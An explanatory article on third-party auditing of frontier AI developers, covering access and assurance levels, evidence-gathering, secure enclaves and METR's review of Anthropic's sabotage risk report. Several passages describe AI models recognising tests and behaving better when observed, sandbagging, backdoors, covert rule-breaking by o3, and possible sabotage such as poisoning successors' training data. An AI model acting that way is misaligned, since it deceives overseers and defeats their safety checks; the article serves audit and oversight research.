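# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers: partial access, sampling and observer effects

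## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, people from outside the company check its statements about the safety and security of its AI models, and check how it trains, tests and uses them. The auditors see some information that the public does not. The developers concerned are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train "frontier" models, which are general-purpose systems close to the best available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, defines "close" as within one year of the state of the art.

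### From training run to release

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer sets the weights in a training run, in which software feeds data to the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Further runs teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks. During a project, the developer saves many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. People test, copy and release these checkpoints. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Testers want to read it because it can reveal abilities and risks that the final answer does not.

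Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, fixes what it can and tests again, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The developer usually releases the model with a system card, a report that describes the model's properties and risks and gives some test results. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and somebody else has to check.

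Outsiders normally see little of this process except its end. They can use the released product and read the system card, which often gives few details of how the developer reached its results. They learn only roughly what kinds of data the developer used for training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university index of what AI companies disclose, summarizes Anthropic's sources as web crawling, the company's own products, licensing, human annotation and data generated internally. Readers can learn almost nothing from this list about what any particular training run taught the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, even specialist testers mostly had the same access as ordinary customers at the end of 2025, and seldom saw training data, chains of thought or basic documents about training.

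Third parties that do test models before release have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model but got four. According to the standard SecureBio follows in its disclosures, 20 business days or more are often necessary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that limited time makes testing less rigorous, as does limited access to models and information. They add that the European Union's code of practice for such models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

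Release is also a poor marker of when risk begins, because companies use models internally before the public sees them and never release some of them. At any moment, a developer may have several checkpoints, research models, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An outsider can therefore be right that the flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system at the same company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

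### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that it tested a new model for hacking ability and that the score stayed below the company's own limit. An outsider could give the model hacking tasks and count the successes. This is an evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do. An outsider could also obtain the logs and confirm that the developer ran the test on the checkpoint customers now use and got the reported score. This is verification, which determines whether one specific claim is true.

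An audit can include both, and it ends in a judgement about systems and practices. The auditor might ask whether the company's policy required this test, whether models in internal use went through it too, who could overrule a bad result, and whether staff followed the written procedure when a launch date was close. The auditor needs a standard to judge the answers against, such as the company's stated policy, a regulation or good industry practice. In an audit, interviews, decision records and internal documents matter as much as access to the model.

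*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether these jobs belong together. It criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* by name and argues that generating new facts and weighing existing evidence are very different work. It says that people who try to break into a company's computers gain little from being in the same organisation as those who judge its overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a related distinction between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing its safety claims by different methods. This distinction is useful even if one organisation does both. A reviewer who only confirms that a developer reasoned well from its test results adds no measurement, so any flaw in the test carries over to the review.

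Evaluators of AI developers have sometimes been reluctant to call their work an "audit". METR, a nonprofit that began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, online by May 2024, METR said this work should not be considered an audit because confidentiality agreements covered it, METR had no right or duty to disclose its findings, nobody formally expected the results to affect release, and the access was too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further and never had the final version. The blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* added that METR seemed to have had no special access since. METR's later work went deeper. Its publications list records a review of a risk report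 by Anthropic in October 2025 and, in March 2026, the results of a three-week attempt to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, also in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their chains of thought. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, another AI company, and outside researchers investigated. In late September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". By mid-October, Anthropic had given a METR team access close to that of employees, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

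Because of the "or" in the accord, a company could satisfy the wording with a narrow measurement of one model. Even the 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report is a borderline case. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their levels of assurance, but concede that work at that level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

### Assurance, error and deception

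Assurance is the degree of confidence an audit gives that its conclusion is right, whether or not the conclusion is favorable. An auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Accountants distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. The level of assurance depends heavily on how much the auditor relies on representations, which are formal statements by the developer that the auditor accepts without checking. For example, "We have described all major training runs" is a representation unless the auditor has some way to look for others.

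Confidence that a developer has made no mistake differs from confidence that it is not lying. A mistake is an unintentional misstatement. In the hacking example, an engineer may have tested last week's checkpoint instead of the one that went on sale. The log and the release record would then identify different checkpoints, and an auditor who compares them will find the mismatch because nobody has tried to remove it.

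Now suppose that somebody wanted a low score. Test results vary from run to run, so a single run might have a 30% chance of scoring below the limit by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run scores below the limit is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The developer then gives the auditor only that run's log. The auditor finds a genuine test, on the right checkpoint, with exactly the reported score, so the comparisons that exposed the engineer's mistake show no discrepancy.

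Repeating the test would help, since each fresh run has a 70% chance of landing above the limit. Brundage and colleagues expect a months-long audit that includes such repetition to catch cherry-picked results as well as sloppiness, but not an undisclosed training run or a long effort at concealment. If the developer has never mentioned a second, riskier model, the auditor has no reported result to repeat. The paper calls this the completeness problem. The auditor has to confirm that nothing important is missing from the material, and cannot do so by inspecting that material more closely. Evidence not selected by the developer would help, such as a full account of what its chips were doing, or statements from employees who can speak without permission.

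Financial auditors have long faced this limit. They have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud when the auditor promised only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an AI audit should either explicitly exclude some kinds of deception from its scope or require unusually deep access, heavy testing and strong penalties for misrepresentation. Stating the exclusion is easier, and it is honest, but it helps only if readers of a short favourable report know about it.

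### A developer that knows more, selects and reacts

Deception is the extreme case of a more ordinary difficulty, which is that the developer knows far more than the auditor. Some of that gap is defensible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company says it aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Even so, METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Withholding the architecture is awkward because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual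 property can also bear on a model's risks, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters.

The developer also chooses much of what the auditor sees. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2025, Anthropic provided all the non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on such evidence. Readers can discount those conclusions, but they still lack any evidence Anthropic did not offer.

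OpenAI's programme of November 2026 raises the same difficulty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. But the terms differ by assessor. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, but that OpenAI may withhold information from it on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property and will pick the staff it can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive had said he would grant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat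 Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of that commitment, but thought the partners credible and the investigations valuable. Both judgements seem right, since an assessor can learn a lot from material the company selected, as long as nobody treats it as a fair sample of the whole.

Finally, the observed party (the company, its staff or the model) may act differently because somebody is watching.

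A company that can see an auditor's tests can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can neither watch nor influence. They also point out that an outsider checking how a company polices its customers learns little if the company gives the outsider's account special treatment.

An auditor's interviews are less informative if employees believe that speaking candidly could endanger their jobs, whether or not they are right. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed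 his characterisation. One former employee's account cannot establish how widespread the fear is.

The model, the least familiar of the three, may pick up from its inputs that it is being tested and change its behaviour to pass. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement that NPR quoted, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test setting. He nonetheless saw fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue some goal far beyond those tasks. A developer's honesty does not protect against this observer effect, because a model that behaves well only when tested also misleads the company's own testers.

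## What can an auditor learn at each depth of access?

An auditor who can only ask a model questions will struggle to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is not showing it. Deeper access helps, but there are several kinds, and a developer can grant or refuse each separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time.

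### The model, the information and the time

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. The developer can supply versions that customers don't use, such as earlier checkpoints or a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse harmful requests. It can also share raw chains of thought and let the auditor switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These extras help the auditor tell a refusal from an inability, since both score zero on a test. Even with all of them, the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the result depends heavily on how skilfully the auditor prompts. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

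Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the model's internals. The auditor can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and may also see some activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the auditor chooses.

Access to token probabilities saves an auditor a lot of sampling. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a short question about a software flaw a 4% probability. An auditor who asks 20 times has a 44% chance of never seeing that answer, and may conclude that the model does not know it. With token probabilities, the auditor would see the 4% at once. That figure matters because an attacker who can check answers and asks 100 times has about a 98% chance of getting the right one. This method works less well for long tasks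 with many steps, since no single token carries the answer. Fine-tuning access helps an auditor estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. If a model still fails after training on similar tasks, the failure is better evidence of inability than a failure at the first attempt.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter any part of the model. The auditor can see all the activations, use gradients to find how small changes inside the model would change its output, and train the model towards any objective. The auditor can then calculate which inputs are likely to break a safeguard instead of guessing, or build probes, which are small detectors that check the activations for signs of behaviour such as deception. Researchers have used these methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found harmful behaviour that questioning the models had missed. According to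 Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

An auditor can use information about the training data, the way the developer deploys the model, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards. For each of these, a developer can disclose anything from a bare assertion to the underlying records. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR could only accept or reject this representation. Full transcripts of the internal tests would have let METR check the results itself, and they can also show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Information about training data can change how an auditor interprets a high score. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, recall that GPT-4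 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The result is less impressive if the training data held many such drawings of animals, as it may have.

The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests, because they cannot design new ones or rerun those that went wrong. But during a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model and release something quite different from what the evaluators received.

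More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Token probabilities can shorten testing because the auditor needs fewer samples. But a team with four days cannot make much use of a thousand pages of documents, and an auditor with the full training dataset may still miss a backdoor if they can only query the model.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels:

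- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the classifiers' responses and a detailed description of the developer's test methods. It suits a model with a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

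AL1 and AL2 assume an audit of at least 20 business days, and AL3 assumes a longer one, so the one-week examinations of Claude were too short even for AL1. The paper still describes AL2 as clearly feasible for the companies. Developers have already granted parts of this access on separate occasions. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses.

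### From access to assurance

These levels describe what an evaluator receives to test a model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Audits at the higher levels cover the whole company and rely increasingly on compute accounting, which means tracking what a developer's chips were doing so that an undeclared training run would show up as a gap. The paper gives the cost estimates in the table "with very high uncertainty".

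| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Typical access** | Queries to several versions, with chains of thought and token scores; written representations; some interviews | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute records; decision records; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; training data; compute accounting; authority to examine any process | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of weights, data and hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams |
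| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Example conclusion** | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | The auditor sees all major training runs, and the accounting confirms no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for evasion |
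| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; material misrepresentations | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that only sophisticated prompting or training brings out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

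When Brundage and colleagues published this scheme in January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The right-hand half of the table therefore describes proposed audits that nobody had yet carried out.

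Each of the first three assurance levels roughly presupposes the access level with the same number. However, AAL-1 includes the scores used to compute token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access, and its example of a three-week evaluation is shorter than the 20 business days of AL1. More importantly, an auditor with full white-box access to one model still cannot tell from it whether the developer has trained another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for inferring the state of the whole company from one part, and AAL-1 leaves room for several kinds of this error.

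Real arrangements do not always fit either scale. METR's team at Anthropic has near-employee access and can go well beyond the documents and interviews of AAL-1. But AAL-3 requires the authority to examine anything the auditor likes, which the team lacks because Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models. AAL-4 matches none of the access levels, because it depends more on hardware and cryptographic checks on training than on closer examination of the model.

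### One claim at increasing depth

A developer might claim that its new model "cannot meaningfully help with a novel cyberattack." An auditor who tests only the public product will run into refusals and usage limits. If the model solves none of the hacking tasks, the result may reflect these safeguards more than the model's ability.

With black-box access to a helpful-only version, an auditor can start to treat the model's failures as evidence that it lacks a capability. The auditor can then write something like the AAL-1 conclusion in the table, which concerns almost exactly this claim but is weaker in two ways. It replaces "cannot" with "no evidence that it can", and "meaningfully" with "reliably". A model that succeeds one time in 25 is not reliable, but it could meaningfully help an attacker who is able to try repeatedly.

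At grey-box depth, the auditor can fine-tune the model on hacking tasks to see whether it improves, and can rerun some of the developer's own tests. The auditor could then fairly conclude that the model failed a given set of tasks even after a stated amount of extra training, and that the developer had described its tests accurately. This comes much closer to showing that the model cannot do the tasks, although someone with more money or better training data might still get it to succeed.

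White-box access helps an auditor check whether the model is failing on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The auditor can look for internal signs of sandbagging and alter the model's activations to see whether a hidden ability appears. If the auditor finds nothing, they can report that neither further training nor direct manipulation brought out the ability. This is about the strongest claim an auditor can make about a single model, and it still depends on how good the auditor's tools are.

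Some doubts remain at any depth of access. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) asks whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, test real offensive ability or just puzzle-solving. If they test puzzle-solving, white-box access will only help the auditor measure the wrong ability more precisely. An attacker may also use better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Charnock and colleagues point out that scaffolding can change performance significantly while the underlying model stays the same. The auditor therefore needs to say which tasks, tools and kinds of user the conclusion covers.

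### The case for white-box access

The strongest recent argument for deeper access concerns models that behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research wrote *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works. The paper starts from the observation that several recent models have written in their chains of thought that they might be in a test. An auditor who reads the chain of thought can see such a suspicion only if the model writes it down.

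Apollo supports this with experiments that ordinary users could not have run. In a project with OpenAI, it edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that translates activations into words. It found signs of unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for suspicion the model expressed.

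Apollo Research asks developers to give evaluators, at minimum, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the intermediate activations. It also asks any developer that has found a way to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested to let outside evaluators use that method. Apollo says outside evaluators should generally have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

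Much of this list is not white-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it. They class raw chains of thought and helpful-only versions as black-box access, and fine-tuning and a view of some activations as grey-box. Only the request to change the model's internal state while it runs clearly belongs at the deepest level. The minimum that Apollo wants therefore lies somewhere between AL2 and AL3, and a developer could grant most of it without exposing the weights.

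The experiments with o3 show that its beliefs about testing affected its conduct, because its conduct changed when the researchers changed its reasoning. The Mythos Preview figures are less certain, since they are only as accurate as the tools that produced them, and there is no independent record of what the model "suspected" to check them against. The parity rule also has a gap, because a developer that never builds a tool for its own testers has none to share with outside testers. Apollo earns its living from this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the outcome, though that hardly affects the experimental results.

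### What developers stand to lose

Developers worry that audits will expose trade secrets, make the weights easier to steal and take up staff time. Even modest access can reveal secrets. For example, researchers have worked out the undisclosed width of a commercial model's internal layers using only token probabilities. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or tests its classifiers will also have notes on how to get past the safeguards, and those notes could leak. Someone who audits several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

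Theft of the weights is less likely and much more serious, because whoever has the weights has the model. In a partial precedent, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. They rate each type of access against each type of risk, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate permission to read a model's internals as a high theft risk. They consider permission to change those internals the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Access to queries and test results is among the safest, although a competitor can use a large number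 of queries to train an imitation.

These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their examples come from outside auditing. Google supported the study. They count fine-tuning as a change to the internals, which puts one of the most useful grey-box tools in the most dangerous class. They propose sandboxing the fine-tuning, so that the auditor works on a sealed-off copy and cannot damage the product.

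Staff time is also a problem, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions, supervise visitors and negotiate terms, often in the weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, both of which other industries use.

The Forum, whose members are the developers, presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", while training data and weights stay protected, and should first demonstrate that they can handle sensitive material. The developer chooses when and how deeply to involve them. The demand for security is reasonable, given the leak of LLaMA's weights. The rule of minimum information is harder to accept, because an auditor often learns what was necessary only after seeing it, and here the developer being audited decides what is necessary. Brundage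 and colleagues propose that if a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, with an arbitration process for disputes.

### Opening the model without giving it away

Several remedies keep sensitive material in the developer's hands. The developer can host the model and run the auditor's white-box tools on it, so the auditor receives the results but never the weights. For documents, the developer can lend the auditor a monitored computer or have the auditor work on its premises under supervision. It can also set accounts to expire automatically and log every file the auditor opens.

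Brundage and colleagues also borrow the "clean team" from company mergers. Before a merger, a small group examines the other company's confidential figures in a closed environment, called a "clean room", and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an audit, two members of the team might read the details of a training method on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and pass on only what the conclusion requires. If material is too sensitive even for that, they suggest that an AI system could summarize it, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

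All of these arrangements protect the developer, and most let the developer watch the auditor at work. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this undermines the audit. Test questions that pass through a developer's servers can end up in its training data, after which a high score means little. A developer that knows the scoring method can also improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from cues such as steering wheel position and the duration of the drive, and polluted more the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows about every evaluation and controls the model throughout.

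They call the solution mutual privacy and define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. If these also overlap, the problem is mutual. The second overlap arises because a developer wants assurance that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the auditor's questions. This overlap is easy to miss because the developer has no obvious need for the questions themselves.

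Hiding the tests from the developer limits how much it can help the evaluators. After an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback but think that better access and information would recover many of the benefits of collaboration. Accepting it seems right for an audit meant to check the developer, but working together may well be better when the aim is to find as many faults as possible before release.

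If both sides could agree on a neutral intermediary, it could see the secrets of both and report to each only what that side needs. A technical alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that keeps code and data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. Before anyone sends in secrets, the hardware produces a signed record of the software inside, and each party checks that record against what it expects, a process called attestation.

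*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how an evaluation would work. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. They can first exchange dummy versions to check that their code works together. Each then uploads its real material, with parts of the code redacted if necessary, and both review and approve what will run. PySyft, an open-source program from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinates these steps.

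*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes other techniques that OpenMined can combine with enclaves, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. However, Bucknall and colleagues note that existing proposals for auditing with such proofs assume the developer can see the whole audit, so they protect only one side.

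### What the pilots have achieved

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported a small first trial of this approach, run by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI institute. Neither side risked any secrets, because GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing the computation and agreeing to it. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

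In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model inside an enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the tests, which were run on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute then used prompts of its own. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

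The pilot showed that a large company will put a commercial model through such a process, which had been in doubt. The depth of access was still modest. Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, not its most capable, and the evaluators did black-box testing, sending prompts and collecting responses. The pilot kept this testing private for both Google and the evaluators, but it didn't provide the access to activations or fine-tuning that Apollo asks for. Google also supplied the cloud service, so the evaluators' privacy depended on the attestation and the hardware, with no independent host as a further safeguard.

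Larger models will be harder because they run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model. NIST, the American standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

A developer could seal a safer version of the model in the enclave than the one customers use, and an evaluator who cannot see the weights would have trouble noticing. To address this, Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2 a statistical signature of the model's behaviour that the auditor can compare with the behaviour of the public product.

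## How does an auditor test a claim it cannot check in full?

Suppose a developer releases a model only if it completes fewer than 25% of the tasks in a hacking test, and states that its new model met this limit. An auditor with a few weeks and partial access cannot check the whole claim, but can work out what must be true for it to hold. The developer must have tested the model that customers now use and reported the score accurately. The model must not have deliberately underperformed, and no safeguard can have stopped it partway through a task. The tasks must also resemble the attacks that worry the company.

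Auditors break a claim into its assumptions because some matter more than others and some are easier to check. METR calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the conclusion would fail without it. For example, testing the wrong checkpoint would make the score irrelevant, while a misprint in the number of tasks would hardly matter. For each load-bearing assumption, the auditor asks what evidence would look different if the assumption were false, and how far to trust that evidence.

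Here are six kinds of evidence that the developer tested the model now on sale, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Representation: the developer states that the two models are the same.
- Document: a release record from before the audit gives the same checkpoint as the test report.
- Interview: the engineer who ran the test describes it with no manager present, and the account fits.
- Direct inspection: the auditor opens the test log and the deployment system and compares the identifiers.
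- Reperformance: the auditor runs the test on the public product and gets a similar score.
- Independent source: somebody the developer does not control, such as another evaluator, tested the same checkpoint and kept the results.

The order is only a guide, based on how hard it would be for the developer to get the evidence wrong or to shape it. For example, an outside evaluator who had the model for four days may know far less than the engineer. Reperformance repeats any flaw in the original test, so if the model recognised the test and held back, the auditor gets the same misleading score again. Combining kinds of evidence that would fail for different reasons can reduce this risk. If an assumption still rests on a representation, the auditor should tell readers that it was taken on trust.

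### Is the tested model the one on sale?

An auditor can sometimes check this assumption from outside by comparing what the two models write. Asking each model a question once is not enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues (2024) treated the problem as a comparison of two samples, in which the auditor collects many answers from each source and tests whether the two sets differ more than two batches from one model would. They designed the method for customers who pay for a model over the internet and cannot see what the provider is running. They tried candidate tests on a million answers from five models, including versions that were quantized (compressed by storing the weights less precisely) or watermarked.

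One measure they used is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts with a score k for how alike two answers are, such as the number of positions at which both have the same token. If x and x′ are separate answers from the tested model, and y and y′ are separate answers from the product, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over many answers. The first two terms measure how alike answers from one source are, and the last term measures how alike answers from different sources are. If both sources are the same model, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

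For example, suppose an auditor asks for the name of a fruit. The tested model answers "apple" 60% of the time and "pear" 40% of the time, while the product answers "apple" 40% of the time and "pear" 60% of the time. Two answers from the same source match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two answers from different sources match with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. MMD² is then 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. The auditor has only samples, so the measured gap is usually not zero even when the two sources are identical. To see whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can pool all the answers, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often the gap between the groups is at least as large.

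The method did much worse in a later study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which tested it against providers that make small or occasional substitutions. When the provider swapped a smaller model for its quantized version, the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real substitution, stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random, honest or not, would also have a power of 0.05. The study also considered a provider that uses the substitute for only some requests. This is hard to catch because MMD² is multiplied by q² when a fraction q of requests goes to the substitute. If one request in five does, the 0.08 in the fruit example falls to 0.0032.

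Comparing outputs can also raise false alarms. The same model can produce noticeably different outputs on different software, even at a reputable provider, so a difference does not show that anybody swapped the model. Small substitutions, such as a compressed version of the model, may matter less for a safety audit, since further training that gave a model new abilities would probably change its answers more than compression does. But a narrow change might appear only on prompts the auditor never tried. The comparison is therefore most useful for raising questions that the auditor can then try to settle from logs and release records.

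### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

Many important claims have no score that an auditor can recompute. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A model might, for instance, poison its successors' training data.

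The report divides this risk into nine pathways and makes three general claims about the model Claude Opus 4. The first is that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second is that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. The third is that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable across conversations.

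METR examined this argument over about ten weeks for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review of it, sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment, and its internal evidence for deciding that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous ability. METR also had its own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint.

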